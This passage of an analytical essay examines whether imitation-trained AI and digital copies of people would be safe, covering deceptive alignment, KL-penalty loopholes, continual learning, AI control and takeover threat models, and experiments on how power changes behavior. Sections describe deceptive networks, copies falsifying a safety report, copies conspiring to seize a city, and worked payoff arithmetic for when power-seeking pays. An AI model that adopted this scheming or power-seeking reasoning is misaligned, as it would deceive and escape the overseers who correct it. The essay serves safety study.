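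Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect rewards, and that the paper says only that deceptive alignment might happen. They also argue that the agent's beliefs would not arise naturally. It would have to believe that it lives in a program on Earth, that training will end, and that its outputs will then affect a lasting world. An agent that exists only because it helps to predict Ruth needs none of these beliefs, and can treat the world as ending with the current calculation.

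That point is stronger for a network trained only on Ruth's invoices. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including plenty about how people train and release neural networks, so the models could learn this information. But a network can represent a fact to predict what people write about it without any part of the network using that fact to decide what to do. Nobody has shown a pure imitator going from representing such facts to acting on them.

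Their other objection is about the training procedure. To predict well, the deceptive network must contain something that computes what Ruth would do. During training, the agent only approves that answer every time, and as Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore gradually repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting the occasional cases where the prediction is off.

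There is a gap in this that shows up in a simple case. Say that Ruth gives a discount to 70% of the regulars who ask, and the network predicts exactly 0.7. When she gives one, training pushes the prediction up, by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When she refuses, it pushes the prediction down in proportion to 0.7. The average push is:

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

Single examples still shift the parameters, but once the predictions are exactly right, training for accuracy doesn't consistently push toward removing the agent. Cohen and Hutter's argument works best while the network still has something to learn, which is probably always true of a real network trained on a human. Other parts of training, such as a penalty on large parameter values, can also push against parameters that don't improve the predictions.

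They concede that the argument is not conclusive. It depends on how the network is built, and it gets more complicated if the agent and the part that predicts Ruth share parameters. In that case they expect the agent's other abilities to fade from disuse, just as a network trained to recognize both pictures and sounds would lose its skill with sounds if it were then trained only on pictures.

AI researchers also disagree about which networks training favors among those that predict equally well. A direct model of Ruth, if it is good enough, approaches a model of her brain, which takes a long description. A compact reasoner might instead work out what someone like Ruth would do from general facts about evolution, upbringing and hardware stores. It would have a shorter description but need more computing time. If training favors short descriptions, it is more likely to produce the reasoner,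 which is closer to the worrying kind of system. If it favors quick calculations, it is more likely to produce the direct model. One piece of evidence for the direct model is that it is much easier to get a language model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving one than by setting up a case where it must find the solution to predict what a person will do. This evidence comes from existing models, and the people who fear the compact reasoner expect it to appear only in stronger ones.

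An imitator that accurately matches the recorded behavior could still be deceptive, but the argument that it is deceptive has more unsupported steps than the argument that it is a plain simulation.

### Which mistakes should an imitator make?

A more ordinary problem arises when the machine can't do what the person does. Christiano discusses this in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. He first defends imitation on the grounds that a "copycat" would never do anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way. He suggests interpreting what the user would do "in the AI's situation" by imagining the user operating the machine by remote control. If the user is bad at steering a robot arm, an AI can help by handling the basic movements, and the system then imitates the person and the helper together.

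He then describes a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because the person sometimes knocks them over but never stacks them that slowly.

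The same thing could happen in the store. When customers complain, Ruth usually hears from their tone what would satisfy them, and she settles the matter in three minutes. One time in 20 she loses her temper and the customer storms out. An imitator that works only by text can't hear tone. It could settle complaints by asking a series of patient questions, which Ruth never does, but it can be rude exactly as she is. Let q be the imitator's probabilities and p be Ruth's. One way to measure the distance is:

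Σ q · log(q / p)

An imitator that is rude to everybody scores 1 × log(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0. One that ever asks any of the patient questions scores infinity, because Ruth never asks them. Minimizing this measure therefore produces an imitator that insults every customer who complains.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with p and q swapped from their order in behavior cloning. In the usual order, both policies score infinity because neither ever takes the action Ruth takes 95% of the time, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

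Somebody therefore has to decide which departures from Ruth's behavior matter, and the obvious way is to specify what the actions are for. The developers can infer Ruth's goals from her behavior and have the system pursue them, or have it maximize a rater's score for how well each action serves its purpose. Christiano thinks falling back on maximization is sensible, and he called it the only response that anyone really understood at the time. But it brings back the kind of system that imitation was meant to avoid, since the developers have deliberately given it a goal. The system might find a way of satisfying customers that Ruth never imagined and would hate.

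Many current systems already combine imitation with a goal. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reinforcement learners that developers penalize for straying from a purely predictive "base policy". They show that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system when the base policy is only a learned prediction of a trusted person.

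Part of the reason may be that a predictor is unsure what the person would do in strange circumstances. On a normal day, the base policy might give emptying the account a probability of one in a million, so a system that did it would incur a penalty of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. On a day unlike any in the record, the base policy might give it 1 in 20, and the penalty would fall to log(20) ≈ 3.0. A system optimizing strongly enough for the reward could look for strange days because the penalty is lower then.

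### Does uncertainty make an imitator safer?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used an AI that imitates people as an example of one that acts in the world without being goal-directed. A commenter objected that if the person is goal-directed, the imitator has to do the same kind of reasoning to predict what the person would do in a new situation. The commenter argued that an imitator that can't do this won't work outside its training examples.

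Shah agreed that an imitator could get some of its goal-directedness from the person, but he thought a goal borrowed this way was different. If Ruth gave up hardware and opened a bakery, a system that kept learning from her would switch to selling bread. It would not resist the change, whereas a system that pursued hardware sales for their own sake might. The commenter pointed out that this depends on the system continuing to learn from Ruth. A system frozen after ten years of hardware would probably go on selling hardware after she switched. Shah accepted this and said he meant a system that keeps learning.

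He also denied that such a system would be as goal-directed as the person. In practice it would be unsure what Ruth wanted, and he expected this to weaken its instrumental goals. If it had seen her acquire a resource, it would acquire that resource in the same way. In a new situation, it might check with her first. He cited the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model of a machine that is unsure what its owner wants.

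A version of the calculation goes like this. The empty store next door comes up for rent, and the imitator thinks there is a 70% chance that Ruth would be glad to have it, worth $40,000 to her, and a 30% chance that it would be a $60,000 mistake. If it signs the lease without asking, the expected value is:

0.7 × 40,000 − 0.3 × 60,000 = $10,000

If it asks, and Ruth knows her own mind, it signs only in the good case:

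0.7 × 40,000 = $28,000

Asking saves the agent an expected 0.3 × $60,000 = $18,000, so it has a reason to let Ruth overrule it. That saving is the only advantage of asking, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, asking saves 0.01 × $60,000 = $600, and at 100% it saves nothing. The advantage also disappears if Ruth takes a week to answer and the lease will be gone by then.

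So an imitator that is unsure and able to ask may well be less goal-directed than Ruth, but one that is sure of a goal it has inferred may be more goal-directed, because it can pursue that goal by means she would never have thought of. Direct imitation is safer in this respect. If Ruth became ten times as clever, she would get better at running her store, while a direct imitator given ten times the computing power should only get better at imitating Ruth as she was recorded.

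Shah was also clear that ordinary imitation learning does not ask the person what to do. In a new situation it extrapolates, so it might acquire the new resource, leave it alone or burn it. A system like the one proposed in *Just Imitate Humans?* would ask, because it hands uncertain decisions back to the person. According to a summary of the work by Cohen and colleagues, a method of this kind comes with formal limits on how far the system can stray from trusted behavior, but so far it takes too much computation to run without approximations.

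A faithful copy of Ruth, however, acts as she would, without asking her for permission. Uncertainty makes an imitator safer only while it knows it might be wrong about the person it imitates, so this safety shrinks as the imitator improves.

### Can an imitator keep learning?

Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth, who both work on AI safety, argued in 2025 about whether pure imitation could be useful enough to matter. Wyeth had proposed a plan for safe AI that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. Byrnes replied that pure imitation carries a "horrific capability tax", because people keep learning while they work on something and he thought that a model trained only to imitate them would not. If developers fix this by adding another way of learning, the result is no longer a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion no longer applies to it.

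Byrnes gave the example of an AI that learns Pac-Man from people who were very nice to the ghosts. If developers then let it improve by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. The equivalent in the store would be an imitator that starts with Ruth's manners and then trains itself to increase monthly profit. Ruth doesn't sell extended warranties to confused old men, but the imitator would increase profit by doing so.

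Wyeth said that this was not his plan. He wanted a system trained only by imitation, with better algorithms that would match people over much longer periods. Since people learn, imitating them for longer would include imitating how they learn. The developers would train the system to match a person's behavior, and it would carry out its own version of the person's learning while running.

To test this idea, Byrnes imagined training an imitator on a recording of AlphaZero, a chess program that became superhuman by playing against itself. The recording would show the program improving from a beginner to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level. Byrnes and Wyeth disagreed about whether the imitator could continue the improvement to 3500 with no further training, and they did not settle the question. Byrnes felt strongly that it could not. Wyeth thought that future imitation learners could,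 given roughly as many games as AlphaZero needed and the same ability to simulate them.

Byrnes argued his side in the post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagined giving linear algebra textbooks to a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra. A student new to the subject would find the books unintelligible at first, but her brain would change over weeks of study. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the books would remain unintelligible to it, and Byrnes predicted that it would never be able to build on them. Notes to itself wouldn't help, because it would have to understand the notes too.

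Several readers thought he had blamed imitation for a limit of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer does only a limited number of calculations one after another before it produces each word, whether or not it is trained by imitation, so this limit is weak evidence about imitation in general. Another reader argued that a model might learn to write explanations that it could quickly absorb later. One also cited an experiment in which an imitator seemed to outdo the learning program it had imitated, but then agreed that he had misread the graph, which did not show the imitator doing better than the best it had seen from the program. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment.

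Ruth's case depends on what happens when she starts selling online, after the ten years of records end. Over 18 months and some expensive mistakes, she develops a judgment about online customers that she couldn't write down. An imitator frozen at the end of the records would go on running a good store of the old kind. One that learned as Ruth learns would make similar mistakes and develop similar judgment.

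A faithful imitation has to learn as Ruth learns, because her past is part of her situation. A brain emulation would do this by copying her brain's learning mechanisms. The dilemma therefore applies to trained imitators, and it is most serious for those that must make discoveries no person has made yet.

Byrnes also argues that, in that case, new knowledge needs a test of which ideas to keep, or errors will pile up. He thinks the test will eventually be whether an idea gets results, and that every update based on results dilutes what the system learned from people. If a year of its own experience counts as much as a year of Ruth's, an imitator with ten years of Ruth's experience and 90 of its own gets only 10 / 100 = 10% of its learning from Ruth.

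A more optimistic researcher replied that developers could keep mixing in training on good character, and that people interpret new experience through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes answered that character training works by drawing on what the model learned from human writing about honesty and kindness, so it should weaken as the model moves away from that starting point. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about systems that don't exist. His strongest claim, that results must come to dominate, also seems hasty. People learn a great deal from being surprised, and this can change their beliefs without changing what they want, as it would for Ruth if a customer returned a hammer because it was too heavy.

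Developers are working hard on continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treated it as managing context, which means choosing what text to give a model whose parameters stay the same.

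Some methods do change the parameters. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that learns from expert demonstrations and needs no explicit reward, so it fits Wyeth's plan better than training on profit would. But a trade that nobody has practiced has no experts to provide the demonstrations.

Continual learning would also undermine the usual way of checking whether an imitator is safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that government testers now examine a fixed model, and that their results hold until the developer releases an update. If Ruth's imitator learns from every customer, testers who approved it in January have not tested the system running the store in June. They would have to test it repeatedly or find a way to test how it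 learns.

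## Would a copy of an ambitious person seek power for itself?

Ruth goes home at six, and a faithful copy of her would want to as well. Many of the people a company or government would most like to copy are more ambitious. Victor, for example, is the deputy director of a city's transport department. He is 44, works most Sundays, knows the names of the councillors' children, and intends to be director by 48 and mayor later. The city has so much work for him that it decides to run copies of him. Each copy starts with his memories, his skill with a budget and his plans for the next twenty years.

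Ambition is a lasting desire for more power, status or achievement for oneself. Power here means the ability to enforce one's will on others, and it grows with the number of people one can reach and the choices one has. Ambition is different from competence, and people often have one without the other. Victor's colleague Irene knows more about buses than he does and has twice turned down a promotion. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, points out that many of the smartest people study obscure topics in academia instead of pursuing money or office. People with high rank don't always know more, either. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that rank was unrelated to knowledge of the group's task.

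Wanting power for oneself is also different from wanting it to get something done. An aid worker who needs influence over a minister to build wells would be just as happy if somebody else had the influence and built them, but Victor would not be happy if somebody else became director and ran the buses perfectly. Most arguments about AI treat power as a means to other goals, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), mainly does the same. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that an AI might first want a kind of power as a means and then come to value it for its own sake. This could easily have happened to Victor, who may have started out caring about the buses.

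Nor does ambition imply cruelty. Victor gets no pleasure from hurting people, and somebody with no ambition at all may torment a younger brother.

### The psychology of wanting power

The Harvard psychologist David McClelland called the desire to influence people the need for power. He distinguished it from the need for achievement, which is the desire to do something better or more efficiently, and the need for affiliation, which is the desire to be liked. In *Power Is the Great Motivator*, McClelland and Burnham (1976) measured these needs by scoring stories that managers wrote. One sales manager, whom they call Ken Briggs, scored above the 90th percentile on achievement and around the 15th on power. He had been an excellent salesman but was miserable managing other people. A copy of Briggs would be ambitious, but it would probably try to set a sales record before it sought power over others.

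McClelland and Burnham surveyed managers in one large company and found that more than 70% had a higher need for power than the average person. They counted managers as better if their staff had higher morale. Among the better sales managers, 80% had a stronger need for power than need to be liked, compared with 10% of the poorer ones. An employer that copies its best managers may therefore mostly copy people who want power.

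Inhibition, meaning the signs of self-control in a person's stories, matters more for copying. People who scored high on both power and inhibition tended to write about heroes who used power on somebody else's behalf. They also were elected to more offices and wanted to serve others. People who scored high on power but showed no inhibition more often were rude, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually, and collected fancy cars and big offices. Inhibition is part of the person, so a faithful copy keeps it even without a boss or an auditor. However, all the managers in this research worked inside organizations that could fire them, so the research is better evidence of how inhibited people use ordinary power than of whether they would refuse an extraordinary amount of it.

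Good motives do not guarantee good conduct, even in an office. George Prentice, another manager McClelland and Burnham describe, had the right combination of motives, but his colleagues thought he would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead. He threatened his staff until he was confronted with this behavior at a workshop, and then he began to act more like a coach.

Later researchers divided the desire for power according to how people rise. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, distinguish dominance, which uses force and intimidation to make others afraid, from prestige, which wins respect by sharing expertise. Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, studied the desires behind these strategies and added a desire for leadership, which is a desire to take responsibility for a group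 and direct it toward a common goal. In their studies, people with a stronger desire for dominance tended to be angrier and more verbally aggressive. Those with a stronger desire for prestige tended to fear losing their reputation and to claim higher moral concerns. Those with a stronger desire for leadership tended to be emotionally stable and to help others, and only the desire for leadership uniquely predicted higher rank at work.

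An employer might therefore hope to copy someone who wants to lead but not to dominate. Such people probably exist, but they may be hard to find, because Suessenbach and colleagues also found that all three desires were strongly related to a common desire for power.

Ordinary workplaces provide some protection here. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) found that cynical people wanted dominance more than others did, yet in a study of about 9,000 employees over up to ten years, they were less likely to reach leadership positions. *Rebels with a cause?* describes a possible reason. People who intimidate others can claim influence, but those around them tend to dislike them and seldom grant it willingly, except in conditions such as economic uncertainty or conflict between groups. This protection works only while other people have a say in who rises, and a city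 that runs copies of Victor can give them authority without asking his colleagues.

### Who is "itself"?

Victor has always thought "I want to be mayor", which for him means the same as "I want Victor to be mayor". A copy that knows it is a copy has to choose between the two. Carlsmith notes that copies of one AI might not share a goal, because each might want power for itself, and he compares this to making clones of a psychopathic egoist. Nobody knows what Victor would want if he learned that he was a copy, and asking him may not help much, since he has never had to think about it.

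The simplest possibility is that the copy believes it is Victor. The city could arrange this, at least for a while, by having it work from a simulated office. The copy would apply for the director's job and flatter the councillors, as Victor does. It would be as careful as Victor, because it would think it had a reputation, a pension and a body that the police could arrest. But this caution depends on a lie that gets harder to maintain as the copy's responsibilities grow. A colleague might mention having had lunch with Victor, and the copy, knowing it wasn't there, would realize that it isn't him. It would then have Victor's ambition, a new position and a good reason to distrust the city.

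Suppose instead that the copy knows what it is and still wants the original to succeed. It might regard Victor as something like a brother, or his career as the only one it can have. This copy is much like McClelland and Burnham's inhibited managers in using power for somebody else, but it serves one ambitious man. People sometimes do things for their families that they would be ashamed to do for themselves. If the copy leaks a rival's medical records, Victor can truthfully say he knew nothing about it, and the copy may accept being deleted as a result. A thousand such copies would give Victor a more loyal staff than any politician has had.

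A copy that wants a career of its own may not be able to have one. It can't run for mayor, but it might want a larger budget, more computing time, authority over other copies, public recognition, or a guarantee that nobody will switch it off. Its first rival may be Victor, who has the job and house that the copy remembers working to get. Victor gets ahead by accepted means partly because they are open to him. If the city offers its copies no promotions, a copy with the same ambition has only improper ways to pursue it.

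There may be a hundred copies, each wanting more power than the others. Their rivalry can protect against cheating, because a copy that catches another cheating has a strong reason to report it. But each copy also knows how tempted the others are, which may persuade it to cheat first. Carlsmith points out that AI systems may cooperate in seizing power because they want the same thing or because they make a deal, and a deal means sharing the power they gain.

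To see how much this matters, suppose that control of the city is worth 100 to whoever holds it. A copy acting alone has a 2% chance of getting it, and a hundred copies acting together have a 60% chance. For a selfish copy that values each share of control equally, the two options are worth:

alone: 0.02 × 100 = 2

together: 0.6 × 100/100 = 0.6

A selfish copy has no reason to join the plan. But the joint plan is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to a copy that only wants Victor to be in charge, because the copies don't have to divide anything. Loyal copies are therefore much more likely to conspire than selfish ones.

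Moderate ambition helps less than one might expect. Suppose a copy values each further bit of power less than the one before, so that a hundredth of the control is worth 10 to it rather than 1. The joint plan is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which beats acting alone. People who would never gamble everything to rule alone may still be quite willing to sit on a committee that rules.

### When taking power pays

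Whether any of these copies would break the rules depends on more than what it wants. Carlsmith sorts the conditions into agency, motivation and incentives. He wrote them for AI systems, but they apply to a copy of a person with little change.

Agency means that the system can plan, that planning drives its behavior, that it sticks to its plans, and that it considers taking power as one of its options. Victor has been planning his career for fifteen years, so his copies can plan. People are worse at sticking to plans. Carlsmith's example is someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. People also fail to consider many options. Someone who has never thought of embezzling might reject the idea at once if it came up, but Carlsmith also describes a sociopath who feels no guilt and has never thought of robbing his elderly neighbor. Both have clean records. A copy with new powers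 will notice options that never came up in Victor's job, and then it will matter which of these two people he resembles.

The motivation conditions are that the system cares about what happens in the world, and that it cares over a long enough period to acquire power and use it. Carlsmith considers the period a weak point in the usual arguments about AI, because many of the tasks people give to AI systems are short. An AI that only has to fetch coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to take over the world if doing so would take longer. A short task doesn't give the same reassurance about a copy of Victor, because the copy already has a plan that runs to his retirement.

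The incentives are where a copy may differ most from its original. Carlsmith lists five factors: how satisfied the agent is with its best honest option, how much it wants the power, how much it minds doing what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dreads failing. Carlsmith's own example, in the 2025 essay, is an employee who has an even chance of stealing $10 million but would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. As a rough formula, taking power pays if:

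p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is the value of the power, I is how bad it is to go against one's inhibitions, F is how bad failure is, and S is the value of the honest option.

Victor could get his boss fired by falsifying a safety report. Say that the job is worth 100 to him, he minds lying by 20, disgrace would cost him 200, and his present life is worth 30. With an even chance of success, falsifying the report is worth:

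0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 200 = −60

This is far below 30, so Victor leaves the report alone. He would need a chance of success above 82% before it paid.

Now take the copy that wants a career of its own. It wants the power just as much and minds lying just as much. But it has no family dinners and no prospect of promotion, so its honest option is worth only 5. If it thinks of deletion as a cost of 20, because a hundred others like it will carry on, the same lie is worth:

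0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 20 = 30

The copy falsifies the report, and would do so whenever its chance of success was above 25%. If it dreads deletion as much as Victor dreads disgrace, the threshold rises to 73%, which is still lower than his. The numbers are invented, but as with the manager whose copy often worked unobserved, the copy has the same character in a different situation.

Inhibition is the most durable restraint. If success is certain, the penalty for failure no longer matters, and taking power is the better choice if A − I > S. Even then, an inhibition of 70 is enough to stop Victor, while the dissatisfied copy needs one of 95. But inhibitions tend to apply to particular acts. Victor would never forge a signature, for example, but he might deliberately not forward an email. Carlsmith notes that a very capable agent with many routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions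 don't cover.

The people who run a copy can make a bid for power less likely to succeed and the honest option better, for example by giving the copy interesting work and a real chance of promotion. Carlsmith thinks there may be moral reasons to do this too. But the people running the copy can't change how much it wants power, or how much it minds lying, without making it less faithful. Society discourages crime both by teaching people that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Carlsmith asks "who among us is worthy" of being trusted with any amount of power.

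### Satisfied, or priced out?

Defenders of imitation could object that most ambitious people seek a limited amount of power by accepted means, such as applying for a job or running for office, rather than seizing it whenever they get the chance. At some point they have enough and stop seeking more.

In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett argued that violent takeover has a downside for whoever attempts it, which is one reason he worries about it less than others do. Nearly everyone lives among people who don't share their values, and if that alone made seizing power worthwhile, attempts would be far more common. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that extreme power-seeking is rare because people are roughly evenly matched and gain a lot from cooperating, so their circumstances seldom make the effort worthwhile.

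But these explanations depend on how much someone must give up to gain power, which may be much less for a copy. To be reassured about the copy, we would need to know that Victor would stop even if he could go on without giving anything up.

A participant in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, doubts that people work like that. Two hundred years ago it would have been laughable to call air conditioning a basic need, and now it is normal in hot places. What counts as enough keeps rising. Economists often assume that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. If power works the same way, the gain from doubling the number of people one governs is:

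log(2x) − log(x) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

Doubling x adds the same 0.69 whatever x is, so going from a town of 50,000 to one of 100,000 is worth as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. Each extra person adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. Somebody with these preferences stops when the drawbacks of the next doubling outweigh the 0.69 it adds, and to a neighbor they look satisfied. They differ from a satisfied person only when the next doubling has almost no drawbacks, because they will take it and a satisfied person won't.

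So a moderate career is poor evidence that a person's ambition has a natural limit. It is somewhat better evidence of inhibition, because people have many chances to get ahead dishonestly and some keep refusing. Motives also matter. Someone who mainly wants respect for their skill gets little out of a stolen position, at least if others know it was stolen, but a stolen position works as well as an earned one for someone who wants to dominate.

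### Would the person who took power be worse than an AI?

In a rough research note with a tentative conclusion, Davidson (2025) compares a human who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. His starting expectation is that future AI systems will live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. AI developers try to reward only good behavior, and they can watch a system in training much more closely than anyone can watch a child.

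The person who takes over the world would not be a random person, however. Davidson expects somebody self-obsessed with "dark triad" traits, which psychologists use as a collective name for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathic callousness. A small calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose that 2% of people have such traits and half of them would seize power if they could, while only 1% of everyone else would. The share of seizers with dark traits is:

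(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51%

This depends on power being hard to take. If it became so easy that 90% of the first group and 30% of everyone else would take it, the first group's share of those taking power would fall to about 6%, but the proportion of all people who would take it would rise from 2% to 31%. So if copies find power easy to take, there could be more takeovers, though the people taking power would be less vicious on average.

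Davidson accepts that the same kind of selection counts against AI, since an AI that takes over is one whose training went badly wrong. But he thinks whether an agent takes over depends more on its willingness to cooperate and respect the law than on its ultimate goals. If so, a takeover would mostly show that the AI had not learned to accept human control, and its other values might still be fairly good. He also thinks humans are more likely to act out of sadism or revenge and to make enormous mistakes with threats and commitments, though a person who took advice from an AI could avoid such mistakes. In favor of the human, he notes that bad people often do harm because it is useful to them, and a secure world leader has less need to, though this assumes that holding power doesn't itself make people worse. He leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His main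 reservation is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than kindness.

Many commenters disagreed, and their strongest objection was about extinction. One argued, much like Cohen and Hutter, that almost no competent human would want extinction, while an AI that had taken over would have unpredictable goals, many of which could lead to it. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed nearly everyone if he could have replaced them with something he preferred. The first commenter answered that most human desires involve other people, even the desire to make them cower, and that things might one day improve under a tyrant but can't if everyone is dead. These seem to be good reasons to think a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover to end in extinction, but they don't show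 that it would be less cruel.

Others thought Davidson had relied too heavily on how pleasant current AI systems are, since a deceptively aligned system would be pleasant in training too. One commenter accepted Davidson's argument only if AI systems turn out to be easy to train to have good values. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of training affected only the chance of a takeover, and the commenter said it also affected how bad a takeover would be.

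Another participant listed reasons to prefer a dictator like Stalin to an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Stalin sleeps, wants people to love him, will die, may have children kinder than he is, and has one body that others can harm. Somebody replied that a human who controlled powerful AI might escape most of these limits. A copy would start without most of them, though it would still want people to love it. It would also keep its original's grudges. A copy of Victor, for example, would still resent the councillor who once voted down his budget. Judging by this debate, a copy of an ambitious person is probably less likely than an AI with unknown goals to let humanity die out, but more likely to punish people it remembers.

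## What experiments show about how power changes behavior

When Davidson suggests that a secure world leader would have less need to hurt people, he assumes that holding power doesn't itself make people worse. Lord Acton, a Victorian historian, thought that it does, and his remark that power tends to corrupt is now a proverb. If he was right, a city that copies Victor and puts the copy in charge of the buses may soon be dealing with someone worse than the man it knew. Psychologists have tested Acton's idea since at least 1972, when David Kipnis published a paper called *Does Power Corrupt?*

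### Why directors might cheat more than drivers

Suppose a study finds that the directors of bus companies cheat more often than their drivers. Power may have corrupted the directors, who were as honest as anybody until they got the job. Power may instead attract corruptible people, in which case the directors always cheated, and people who cheat are keener to become directors or better at getting the job. Power may also amplify existing traits. A driver who would enjoy bullying people has few chances to do it, and a kind driver has little to give away, so promotion would make the bully worse and the kind driver kinder. Some people say instead that power reveals character, meaning that the bully has not changed and only now has the opportunity.

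We can't tell these explanations apart by comparing real directors with real drivers, because they differ in many ways besides power. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Suppose that without power, half of all people cheat 10% of the time and the other half cheat 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. The table gives invented figures for how often people in each group would cheat if a lottery put them in charge.

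| If this is true | Honest people | Dishonest people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Power attracts the corruptible | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Power amplifies character | 5% | 35% | 20% |

If power only attracts corruptible people, handing it out by lottery won't change anyone's behavior. But suppose that dishonest people cheat 30% of the time, honest people cheat 10% of the time, and dishonest people hold 80% of the top jobs in ordinary life. The people in those jobs will then cheat 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26% of the time, which is more than the public does. The average alone can't separate attraction from amplification, so the experimenter also has to measure people's character beforehand. A rise in the average doesn't prove that power corrupts either, because amplifying selfishness would also raise the average if most people are a little selfish.

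As with Gyges, a faithful copy would change in whatever way its original would have, whichever explanation is right. But the right explanation affects whom we should copy. If power corrupts nearly everyone, choosing an honest person gives limited protection. If power amplifies character, the choice matters even more than that person's ordinary conduct suggests. If power mainly attracts corruptible people, a copy of someone who never wanted it should be about as trustworthy with power as the original is now.

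### What feeling powerful does to people

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the most influential theory of how power affects people in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). Powerful people control things that others want, and few others can punish them, so they have more to gain and less to fear. According to the theory, power makes people pay attention to rewards, think quickly and automatically, feel good, and act without holding back, while people without power watch for threats, think more carefully, feel worse, and restrain themselves.

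*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, is the first meta-analysis of this theory. It pools 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. The team found that the theory holds up well. Power is linked more strongly to increased attention to rewards than to reduced attention to threats, and it generally encourages boldness more than powerlessness encourages caution. Power affects behavior through attention, thinking and feeling, and feeling accounts for most of the effect.

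*Why power makes people bolder*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article that Sabey's university published about the work, reports that people with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment. Taken together, the findings don't show that powerful people are worse. Sabey compares power to caffeine and thinks it strengthens whatever a person would normally do. Given a director's authority, Victor might settle scores, while Irene, his unambitious colleague, might protect a cleaner whom everyone else ignores.

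That reading favors amplification, but the pooled results don't establish it. If power made everybody a little bolder, powerful people would help more and harass more, whatever their characters. To show amplification, researchers have to find that the same amount of power makes some people kinder and others crueler. A few studies have looked for this. A team led by Katherine DeCelles reported in 2012 that people who cared little about being moral were more prone to self-interest once they had power, and a 2001 study found much the same for people who think of relationships as exchanges of favors.

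### A game in which leaders could take from their followers

Most early experiments gave people only imaginary power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people real power on a small scale in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. A leader's power could grow through more followers or more choices.

In one experiment, researchers recruited 478 students from a Swiss business school and picked 162 of them at random to be leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and chose from either three options or four. The followers sat in the same room but had no say, and nobody knew who was leading whom. Every 100 points were worth $5.60.

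| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (four-option version only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The researchers never used the words "prosocial" or "antisocial" with the players. Compared with the default, the antisocial option gives the leader 50 more points and the followers 60 fewer in total. The very antisocial option gives the leader 150 more and the followers 180 fewer. In both cases the leader gains 5 points for every 6 the followers lose, so the group's total falls.

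When leaders had three options, the probability that they took an antisocial one was 39% with one follower and 61% with three followers. When they had a fourth option, it was 59% with one follower and 78% with three. Leaders got their power by lot, so their character cannot explain these differences. Each version had only about 40 leaders, though, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

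Bendahan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let x be how far the leader pushes his or her own pay, let n be the most that people around the leader would accept, and let p be the leader's power. The leader's satisfaction is:

U = L + l · x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each further step, and c(p) is the discomfort from each step past what people accept. The last term is zero until x passes n. After that, each step adds l and subtracts c(p), so the leader breaks the norm only when c(p) is smaller than l. They assume that discomfort shrinks as power grows. If each step brings $1 and $1.20 worth of discomfort, a leader who goes three steps past the norm ends up 3 × $0.20 = $0.60 worse off. If power lowers the discomfort to $0.80 a step, the same three steps leave the leader $0.60 better off.

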